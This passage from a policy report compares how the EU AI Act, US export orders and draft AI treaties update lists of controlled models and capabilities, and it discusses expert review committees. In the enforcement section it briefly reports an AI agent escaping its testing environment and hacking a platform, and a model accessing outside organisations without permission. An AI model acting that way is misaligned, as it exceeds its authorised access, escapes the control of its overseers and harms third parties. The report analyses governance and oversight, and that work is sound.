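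The lack of published criteria caused practical as well as legal problems. Other developers could not tell whether their models might be next. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that even after the partial restoration, it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns. Lutnick's second letter had an annex, like a treaty, but it listed approved users instead of dangerous items, and he reserved the right to change it at any time.

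Lutnick's order was an interim control that applied "until further notice", with no scheduled review or expiry date. It ended through negotiations between the department and the company. A time limit would not have slowed the order down. For instance, the order could have lapsed after 30 days unless an independent panel had seen the evidence and confirmed it. Mayer Brown suggests another remedy. The government would identify the technical features that make a model worrying and publish them in an existing holding category on the American list, so that every developer would know which features are controlled.

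The order also identified the two models by product name. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, so an entry naming version 5 would have been out of date within five months. An official can fix this with another letter the same afternoon, but it would be a serious problem for a treaty whose members meet every other year.

### The voluntary framework

BIS often follows "is informed" letters with public rules. This time the government relied on a voluntary scheme that President Trump had ordered on 2 June, ten days before the letter. Under the order, developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) explains that security agencies were to build a classified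 benchmark of hacking ability, and a developer could then ask whether its unreleased model qualified for the scheme. Most developers cannot see this capability threshold. Secrecy may stop companies from training their models to the test, but it also means that few outsiders can judge whether the threshold is set at the right level.

The order disclaims any intention to create a licensing requirement. Yet on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the administration cleared a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the treatment of Anthropic had made refusal risky. The think tank has long opposed the president, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion. Kessler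 came close to confirming it at the July hearing, when he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

In early August, officials finished the framework, which tests advanced American models for hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had still not published it in September. In October, the White House and several leading companies released a separate voluntary document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes it as a path towards self-regulation and broadly welcomes it, though he thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

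*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the August framework exempts open-weight models from American companies. The exemption is easier to defend if those models are well behind the frontier, since a review would then delay them for little benefit. But in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at only six to seven months. That month, Epoch AI researchers also reported that one model, GLM 5.3, had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per attack.

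A check before release also matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because nobody can withdraw open weights afterwards the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

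## The European Union's AI Act and its amendable lists

When Commerce Secretary Lutnick restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, he published no criteria for choosing them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has three lists, and it lays down how each one can change:

| List | What an entry does | How the list changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Bans the practice | New legislation |
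| High-risk uses (Annex III) | Makes sellers meet safety and documentation requirements | The Commission adds or removes uses by delegated act |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk (Articles 51 and 52, Annex XIII) | Makes developers test the model, manage its risks and report incidents | Developers notify the Commission of models above a compute threshold, and the Commission can designate others |

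A delegated act is a rule that the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopts under a power the legislators have given it. The legislators are the elected Parliament and the Council, which consists of ministers from the 27 member governments.

### Two new bans in 2026

Article 5 originally prohibited eight practices, such as social scoring and building facial recognition databases from photographs scraped off the internet. The Commission must review the list every year, but only Parliament and the Council can change it, by passing a new law.

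The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that mainly postponed and simplified parts of the Act, added two more. They concern AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

The Commission had proposed the law in November 2025 without either ban. Negotiators met on 6 May 2026 and member governments confirmed the deal a week later, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Parliament voted for it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives 27 July as the date the law took effect, and the two bans have applied since 2 December.

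So full legislation took about a year, while listing chlorpyrifos under the Stockholm Convention took more than five. A deadline probably helped, since the duties for high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August and legislators who wanted to postpone them had to finish before then. The AI Act itself took more than three years.

The new bans are worded to avoid a problem that also arose with the Chemical Weapons Convention: a ban based on purpose misses general systems that can also do harm. The omnibus covers systems that companies intend for making such images. It also covers any system that lacks reasonable safeguards if making them is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The maker of an ordinary image generator can therefore comply by adding good filters.

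An entry on hacking or pathogens could use the same formula. But the omnibus restricts selling and using these systems and expressly leaves developers free to build the underlying capability, so a similar entry would not cover a dangerous model that a company keeps in its laboratory. It is also unclear whether fine-tuning that costs a few cents counts as "significant technical modification". If it does, the maker of an open-weight model might not be responsible for users who remove its safeguards this way.

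### Adding and removing high-risk uses

Annex III covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and migration. It names particular uses within each area, such as software that ranks job applicants.

*Article 7*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows the Commission to add a use to the list only if it falls within one of the existing areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that from the uses already listed. The Commission weighs factors such as how widely people use the system, how autonomous it is, whether it has already caused harm and how easily someone can reverse its decisions. It also considers the benefits, which CITES members need not do when they list a species.

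To remove a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses a significant risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. The Stockholm Convention has no such test for removal.

The Commission can add uses to Annex III only within its eight existing areas, which are based on what companies sell a system for, such as hiring or border checks. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen fits none of these areas, and the Commission could not create a ninth without new legislation.

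Once the Commission adopts a delegated act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from either stops the act. Otherwise, it takes effect throughout the EU. Unlike parties to the Stockholm Convention, member states cannot opt out, so a government that opposes a new high-risk use has to persuade enough others to block it for everyone.

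The legislators delegated the power for five years from August 2024, and the delegation renews automatically unless one of them objects. Either can also revoke it at any time.

The Commission probably cannot use the power yet, because the omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 7 until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. If so, the Commission will be able to use it for only 20 months of the power's first five-year term.

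### How a model gets onto the third list

A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Article 51 classes such a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the abandoned American rule on model weights. Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, but a developer can calculate it before training the model.

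A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The presumption applies without a nomination or a committee vote. It shifts the burden of proof much as the American class ban on fentanyl-related substances does, but the developer can rebut it.

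The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. These criteria could catch a small model distilled from a much larger one. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

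The Commission can raise or lower the threshold by delegated act as hardware and algorithms improve. Unlike the American threshold, the European one does not adjust automatically, and the legislators can object to a change just as they can to a new high-risk use.

### The scientific panel and its alerts

The European Commission adopted rules for a scientific panel in March 2025 and appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists all the members, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and reports that most work in universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland chairs the panel. Eleven members come from outside the European Economic Area, including two Americans and one Chinese national.

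The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60 members and requires at least four-fifths of them to come from the EEA. Each EEA country should have between one and three members, if it has qualified applicants. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests, including relevant interests of close family, and the secretariat publishes the declarations.

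The panel is more independent of companies than of the Commission. The Commission chooses the members and assigns their tasks, and its AI Office, which enforces the rules on models, helps run the secretariat. A request for a company's documents needs the support of a third of the panel and the AI Office's approval.

But members can start work on a qualified alert, which is a formal warning, without asking anyone. According to ai-act-law.eu, the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, which is 31 votes on a full panel. The Stockholm Convention's experts cannot start a review on their own.

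The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model, take stronger measures or close the alert without acting. An alert does not by itself classify a model, so the deadline applies only to this initial decision.

The panel does not appear to have issued an alert yet, and the Commission does not appear to have designated a model. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from late November 2026, mentions neither. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies had lost control of models, and then contributed questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. On 23 November it discussed its first work on evaluations, hacking, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

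### Mostly procedural duties

Once a model is classified, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Unlike the American testing framework, the Act applies these duties to open-weight models above the threshold too. Classification does not ban a model or require a licence.

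Evaluating, assessing and reporting are procedural obligations. The duties to mitigate risk and keep the model secure are closer to substantive ones, but the Act does not define an acceptable level of risk. A voluntary code of practice adds detail, much of it about process. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company could assign all four and still release a dangerous model.

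The Commission can go further in individual cases. After the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September 2026 that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The list therefore works like a reporting tier, and banning a model requires a separate decision.

### What a treaty could not copy

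The Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, while the maximum fine for prohibited practices is 7% or €35 million, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The secretariat of the Stockholm Convention has no comparable power over pesticide makers. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

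The Council's voting rule also addresses India's complaint about the Rotterdam vote, because it counts population as well as states. To pass a law that the Commission has proposed, the Council normally needs 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. An outvoted government is still bound, and the law applies directly without national ratification. EU members accept this because they have spent decades transferring powers over their common market, a history that negotiators of an AI treaty would not have.

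Even with these powers, enforcement has started slowly. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that in the summer an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. The AI Office decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

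Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is its exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market, which might apply to a model that escapes during a test.

The Office also has few people to check what companies tell it. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three campaign groups and several researchers, which points out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and asks that the EU be able to verify claims about training compute, among other things. The limited ability to check these declarations is a serious weakness in a list that depends on developers reporting themselves.

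The AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Treaty members could use access to their markets in the same way, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade with non-members. But a developer can keep a model out of Europe, and then the Act does little to protect Europeans from someone who misuses it elsewhere.

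### Do delegated powers make the law too uncertain?

Companies can object that the Commission's power to change the lists makes regulation hard to predict. A firm may spend two years developing a product and then find that a delegated act has classified it as high-risk. Designation is even harder to predict because Annex XIII does not say how much weight each criterion carries.

For Annex III, the reply is fairly convincing. EU law allows delegated acts to change only "non-essential elements" of legislation, and the Commission must consult experts when preparing them. Article 7 limits the Commission to eight predefined areas, either legislator can object, and a court can annul an act that exceeds the delegated power. The complaint is stronger for designation, because a developer can seek a reassessment or go to court only after the Commission has decided.

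Leaving every change to the legislators would not guarantee certainty either. Companies had been preparing for the duties for high-risk AI systems to start on 2 August 2026, but the law that postponed them by 16 months for Annex III uses was published on 24 July, only nine days earlier.

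## Draft AI treaties with lists that a technical body can change

Several proposed AI treaties would give new international bodies a power like the European Commission's to amend parts of the AI Act. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI wants to stop anyone building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to control it. Its proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has fifteen articles with commentary on each.

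### What the MIRI draft controls

The draft relies mainly on training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The government reports it beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

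Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower limit in a week and the upper one in two years. The upper limit is strict, at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already used three times the limit. The separate rule on further training exists because 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of them already have public weights, but inspectors might still stop large modifications.

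Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly. They propose limiting compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

The draft adds two lists. The first, the AI Technique Whitelist, names the training methods that developers may use above 10²² FLOP. Most treaty lists name what members must restrict, but under this one any unlisted method is banned at that scale. A new method is therefore unlawful as soon as it is invented, so regulators would not have to ban variants one by one, an approach that failed with the opioid schedules. But the draft names no methods and gives no criteria for adding them, so even techniques that every laboratory uses would have to be listed before medium-sized training could resume.

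The draft's second list covers restricted research, which includes work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across unmonitored sites, making AI chips and designing more efficient ones. A Research Controls division classifies each activity as controlled or banned. Governments must monitor controlled research and open it to the division's review. They must prevent banned research, and may not fund, teach or publish it.

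These classes resemble the permit and prohibition tiers of the London Convention on dumping. However, the draft does not specify which activities start in which class or what would justify moving an activity to another class, so governments would be signing a ban whose contents the division would decide later.

### How the limits would change

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, governs the agreement. Below it is the Coalition Technical Body. The Council appoints the body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall them. A change goes through these steps:

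1. The technical body gathers evidence, partly by testing models that developers have trained within the limits, and proposes a change through the Director-General.
2. Either Council member can veto it.
3. If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can act at once, without waiting for the Council. This power covers the compute thresholds, the boundaries of restricted research, and the number of chips an owner may keep outside monitored sites.
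4. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, which requires both members to agree.

The emergency power works as an interim control, which the Stockholm Convention lacks, and it has an expiry date, unlike Commerce Secretary Lutnick's order against Anthropic. The power does not cover the whitelist, so the Director-General could not quickly remove a method that turned out to be dangerous.

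The wording leaves other gaps. The draft does not make clear whether an ordinary change takes effect if both Council members stay silent, since it calls the change a proposal in one place and a decision open to veto in another. Ordinary changes also have no deadline. Nor does the draft say whether the Director-General could reimpose a lapsed change on the thirty-first day, which would make the time limit largely ineffective.

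The Council can amend the articles themselves by consensus. Other members can suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they cannot vote on amendments or opt out of them. A member can withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

### What the other proposals specify

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a conditional treaty run largely by national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. The institutes would set and revise a compute threshold and audit models above it during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause. The paper does not give a figure for the threshold or say what happens when two institutes disagree. They probably would, since the earlier proposals it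 reviews set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. One of those proposals, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would have members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year compute treaty. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. The conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could leave with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time taken to build a leading AI data centre so far.

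Finke surveyed nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties and found none that set specific criteria for ending once it had achieved its purpose. A fixed term has the same advantage as the sunset clause on 64-bit encryption. But developers who expect the treaty to expire can spend its last year preparing for that. The proposal also has no procedure for tightening the limit if five years proves too long to wait.

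A framework convention would leave most of these details to later protocols. Villalobos and Maas suggest naming the protocols at the start, possibly with deadlines for negotiating them, and letting the conference of the parties develop basic verification without a new protocol. Follow-up agreements to past conventions have taken effect at very different speeds. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement took effect 11 and 22 years after the climate convention, but the Montreal Protocol took effect four months after the Vienna Convention.

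*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) goes further and outlines a safety protocol with four tiers of risk. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, and AI in the second tier would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could develop AI in the third tier, and AI in the highest tier would be prohibited until safety measures were good enough. A scientific commission would advise a political council, much as the Stockholm review committee advises the conference. The paper's summary doesn't include a voting rule or steps for moving a system between tiers.

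| Proposal | Who would propose a change | Who would decide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Technical body | The United States and China | Criteria for entries, deadlines for ordinary changes |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Safety institutes | The same institutes | The threshold, a rule for disagreements |
| Finke | A new organisation | The parties | Any way to tighten the limit |
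| Villalobos and Maas | Negotiators of each protocol | States that ratify it | A review committee, listing criteria |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Not stated in the summary | Probably the council | Criteria and votes for changing tiers |

### A bug-finding model under the MIRI procedure

Suppose a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. Criminals could use it to break into networks, and software makers to fix their products. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 was partly about this ability.

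Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would begin by testing the model, but it could require tests only of models whose training or further training a government has declared under the agreement. It could not require tests of an older model, even if somebody discovered a new way of prompting it that brought out the ability. This gap would matter as soon as the agreement took effect, because models that can find software flaws are already on sale.

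If results during training were worrying, the technical body could pause that run or a whole class of runs. A lasting restriction would be harder to impose, because the draft has no list of dangerous capabilities to which the Director-General could add hacking. Lowering the compute threshold would stop every new model of that size, including models that cannot hack.

Restricting the research behind the bug-finding ability would be more precise. But the draft permits and encourages research on specific applications, and bug-finding looks like one. The Director-General would probably have to argue that the method makes AI more capable in general. The Director-General could also argue that a model good at finding flaws could defeat the software that monitors AI chips, since the draft also restricts research that undermines verification. The only standard of evidence for an emergency change is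 that inaction "poses a security risk".

The Council would then have thirty days to approve the change, which is most likely to fail at this stage. Either government could let it lapse by doing nothing. Both have intelligence agencies that benefit from secret software flaws, so both might prefer to keep the ability available to themselves. If both approved the change, it would bind every member without ratification.

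### The same model under a Stockholm-style procedure

Now suppose an AI treaty bans whatever capabilities its annex lists, and copies the Stockholm Convention's steps for adding one.

| Step | Who acts | Evidence | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | A member state | Test results, records of attacks | The developer's own government protects it, and others cannot test the model fully |
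| Screening | Review committee | Whether the model finds serious flaws unaided | Members reject results borrowed from similar models |
| Risk profile | Review committee | Whether it helps attackers do serious damage across borders | Success in a test does not prove harm outside it |
| Control measures | Review committee | Costs to defenders, available substitutes | Security companies and governments seek broad exemptions |
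| Decision | Conference of the parties | The committee's recommendation | More than a quarter of those voting oppose it, or members add exemptions that nobody reviewed |
| Taking effect | Each government | The official notice | The state with the leading developer opts out |

The risk profile would be the hardest step. The researcher Luca Righetti, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. He recommends tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. For hacking, testers could give the model to one group of novices and see whether they break into more practice networks than a second group without it. A clear result would answer most of the doubts about laboratory tests,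 though an objecting state could still dispute how realistic the networks were.

The MIRI procedure allows immediate restrictions but provides no good way to name this ability, while the Stockholm procedure provides a way to name it but no restrictions during the review. Drafters could combine the two by letting an official list a capability provisionally while a committee reviews it. Thirty days would be far too short for such a review, so the committee would need the power to extend the provisional listing, perhaps by majority vote.

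### Two vetoes and a powerful official

Many governments would object that the MIRI draft lets two countries make rules for everyone else. Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that a small Council can act faster. Their reply has some merit, because outvoting either country might achieve little, as with Russia and asbestos. The Council can also admit other members, though each would also have a veto.

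The vetoes also hinder tightening the limits more than loosening them. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the limits against pressure to weaken them. But they also estimate that better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start. The research ban is supposed to slow this progress, but to the extent that it fails, the limits will weaken while the Council is deadlocked. One remedy would be to schedule yearly cuts to the threshold that only a consensus of the Council could cancel.

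Either Council member can end an emergency change, which limits the Director-General's power, but a change could still be dangerous within the thirty days. The draft presumes that unauthorised training over the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. It allows members to respond to such attempts with sabotage or military strikes, as a last resort and subject to the Council's review. By lowering a limit, the Director-General could therefore turn a lawful training run into possible grounds for an attack.

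A laboratory that disagreed with a classification could ask the Research Controls division to reconsider, but the draft provides no independent appeal, whereas developers in the EU can go to court. An appeal panel that ruled within the thirty days would be a modest addition, and smaller states might insist on one.

### Evidence that companies or governments keep secret

Developers know the most about their own models and have reasons to withhold bad results. The MIRI draft addresses this by requiring that the technical body receive all the training code and supervised access to all the data before any run above 10²² FLOP. The body can also demand copies of the model during and after training.

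This creates a different problem, because the technical body must pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Other articles protect trade secrets and keep governments away from models they did not train, and it is unclear which rule would prevail. An American or Chinese company could reasonably fear that the other country's government would get its training code.

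Evidence that a model can find software flaws is itself dangerous, because a good test would produce a list of unrepaired flaws in real software, and two intelligence services would receive it. Publishing the list would be worse because it would help more people exploit the flaws. A similar concern about spreading dangerous information once kept Novichok agents off the chemical weapons schedules. Testers could instead report the flaws to the software makers first and withhold the details until the makers had repaired them.

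Scholefield and colleagues would keep sensitive testing inside national institutes, which may be able to examine only models developed in their own countries. Each institute would then have to accept the others' results. National testing protects secrets better, but a government that distrusts a rival's institute would have little reason to believe its report that a model is safe.

### Limits on research and speech

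The MIRI draft would require governments to stop people teaching and publishing banned research. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a compute limit fails without such restrictions because researchers would keep finding ways to build more capable AI with less compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. If such gains continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to need monitoring, which Scher and colleagues regard as worse than restricting research.

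The ban's wording largely determines how much research it would cover. *Article VIII*, a version on the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, restricts all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning, and any improvement in the efficiency of the most advanced models. The version by Scher and colleagues covers only work that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification. That is an improvement, but somebody still has to decide when a better training method for medical AI is also a better method for AI in general.

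American courts might not allow even the narrower ban. Since 1946, the United States has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The encryption cases also ended without a ruling. Biologists set a gentler precedent at the Asilomar conference in 1975, where they agreed on voluntary guidelines for genetic engineering that prohibited some especially dangerous experiments. A treaty could start by controlling only research, which would leave scientists free to publish while governments found out how much they could lawfully restrict.

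### Would governments accept any of this?

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They sketch a gradual route to it, as a hypothetical rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would next notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

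There has been some movement towards the first stage. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two countries would establish a protocol on the most advanced models. The article argues that the major powers are starting to agree about catastrophic risks even as they compete over nearly everything else. But such a protocol would fall far short of letting foreign inspectors approve a country's training runs.

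A right to leave might make governments more willing to sign. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI more quickly than about most subjects, and so to want a plausible way to withdraw. The MIRI draft makes leaving difficult because its drafters fear that one withdrawal would restart the race. Both concerns are sensible, but a treaty cannot fully satisfy both.

Scholefield and colleagues think the public and governments may act only after AI has caused concrete harm, and they recommend requiring companies to report incidents now so that the evidence exists. If they are right, negotiations could begin suddenly and be rushed. Governments would probably start from whatever text was available, which is a good reason to fix the gaps in these drafts beforehand.

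## Who sits on review committees and how independent they are

The draft AI treaties would give technical bodies a lot of influence, but they contain few rules on who would sit on those bodies. Governments choose the experts who review chemicals for the Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions, whereas the ozone treaties have relied heavily on engineers from industry. Neither arrangement would transfer easily to AI, because a few companies employ many of the people who understand the strongest models and also decide who else may examine those models.

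### Five expert bodies compared

| Body | Size and appointment | Regional balance | How it decides | Conflicts of interest | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm review committee | 31 experts; governments designate them and the conference appoints them | Fixed seats: Africa 8, Asia-Pacific 8, Western states 7, Latin America and Caribbean 5, Central and Eastern Europe 3 | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote if that fails | Signed declarations; a member with a conflict over a chemical can only observe | Yes, except in drafting groups |
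| Rotterdam review committee | 31, appointed the same way | Fixed regional seats | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote if that fails | Signed declarations | Yes |
| Ozone technology and economics panel | About 20, plus larger committees for each industry; the parties appoint the panel's leaders | A goal of about half from developing countries | Consensus, with minority views on record | Regular disclosure | No |
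| Chemical weapons Scientific Advisory Board | 25; the OPCW's Director-General picks them from government nominees | No fixed seats, but a wide spread | Consensus where possible | Members serve as individuals, not for their governments | Mostly closed, with invited speakers |
| WHO drug committee | About a dozen; WHO's Director-General picks them for each meeting | No fixed seats, but a wide spread | No votes on scientific questions | Declarations that WHO staff review | An open session, then closed ones |

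*SC-1/7*, the decision that set up the Stockholm Convention's review committee, limits members to two consecutive four-year terms. It also lets the committee invite up to 30 outside experts, including people from industry, after checking them for conflicts of interest.

The bodies differ most in their voting rules. A WHO expert who disagrees can add a separate statement to the report, whereas the two chemical committees can outvote a dissenting member.

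### Members who answer to governments

Endosulfan is an insecticide that the Stockholm committee reviewed from 2008 to 2010. Indian companies made a lot of it, and a document before the committee contained the claim that a ban would eliminate 6,000 of their jobs. Pesticide Action Network, which campaigned for the ban, replied that the company that made more than half of India's endosulfan had only about 1,200 employees.

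India objected at every stage of the endosulfan review. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *6th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC-6)* (2010) reports that India's member asked the others to stop work on the chemical until they had dealt with her country's complaints. Her predecessor had raised some of the same complaints, and India had also taken them to the conference of the parties, so she was probably presenting her government's position. This is an inference, since the Bulletin records no instruction to her and two experts can honestly read the data the same way.

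Colombia's member asked whether working for a government was itself a conflict of interest. Masa Nagai, the treaty's legal adviser, answered that members are accountable to the conference, not to their own governments. That is the formal position, but members who are civil servants still depend on a ministry for their salaries and promotions.

Government ties can also favour listing. The rules let a nominating government submit its own draft risk profile, and the Swiss member drafted the profile for the brominated dioxins that Switzerland had nominated.

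The voting rule determines how much members' independence matters. On endosulfan, 17 of the 29 members present agreed to hold a vote. The committee then recommended a ban with exemptions by 24 votes to none, with five abstentions, and the conference listed the pesticide the following year. Nobody called a vote on the brominated dioxins in 2025, so three objectors were enough to delay them.

### Speakers with industry ties

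Company representatives usually attend the Stockholm committee's meetings as observers, who can speak but not vote. The 2025 meeting included 30 members and 109 observers of all kinds, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025).

Observers do not always make their ties clear. At the 2010 meeting, a speaker from the International Stewardship Centre said that the US government and industry had found that endosulfan does not cause cancer, and that there was too little information to judge its effects on hormones. Pesticide Action Network searched American trademark records and found that the centre's name belonged to Velsicol, a chemical company, and reported that the centre's executive director was a vice-president there. Velsicol did not make endosulfan but was the only American maker of the key starting material.

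An American official at the meeting corrected part of the speaker's claim, pointing out that the United States had not finished reviewing the effects on hormones. The claim might have gone unchallenged in a closed meeting. A rule requiring observers to declare who pays them would also have helped.

### Data that only producers hold

Even a committee with no conflicts of interest may depend on companies for its facts. In 2025 the Stockholm committee began reviewing an exemption for PFOI, a fluorinated chemical that manufacturers convert into PFOB, which is used to make inhalers. A pharmaceutical trade association reported that inhaler production uses about 15 tonnes of PFOB a year and that less than six grams of PFOI escapes into the environment.

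Members asked whether these figures covered the whole market and how many companies used PFOB. The association knew of two, but was unsure how many made inhalers for cystic fibrosis. Xiao, the Chinese member, had asked experts in China but could not find out whether the country produced any PFOI. The committee has no inspectors, so it invited governments and observers to send more information.

Missing data can change the result of a review. Schäffer, Groh and colleagues (2023), in *Conflicts of Interest in the Assessment of Chemicals, Waste, and Pollution*, cite research on 35 studies that tested whether pesticides harm the developing brain. Companies had withheld nine of these studies from the EU authorities, although the law required them to disclose all 35. Seven of the nine could have altered the official assessments.

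### What the research measured

Schäffer and colleagues argue that experts with financial conflicts of interest should not write assessments for a new UN science panel on chemicals. They reviewed other people's studies and wanted to influence the panel's design.

Half of the industry-sponsored studies of the weedkiller atrazine concluded that it did not harm reproduction or development in animals, compared with 18% of other studies. In Brazil, private laboratories found no toxic effects in the cancer, mutation and reproductive studies that regulators used to register 247 pesticide products. But 84% of the published studies of the same pesticides by public institutions found toxic effects.

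Funding and results are correlated in these figures, and bias is a plausible explanation. But the correlation could also arise because companies mostly run the standard tests that regulators require, while academics choose questions where they expect to find an effect, and journals prefer positive results. Schäffer and colleagues acknowledge that publication bias also affects researchers without industry funding. The nine missing brain studies are better evidence of misconduct, because the companies were legally required to submit them.

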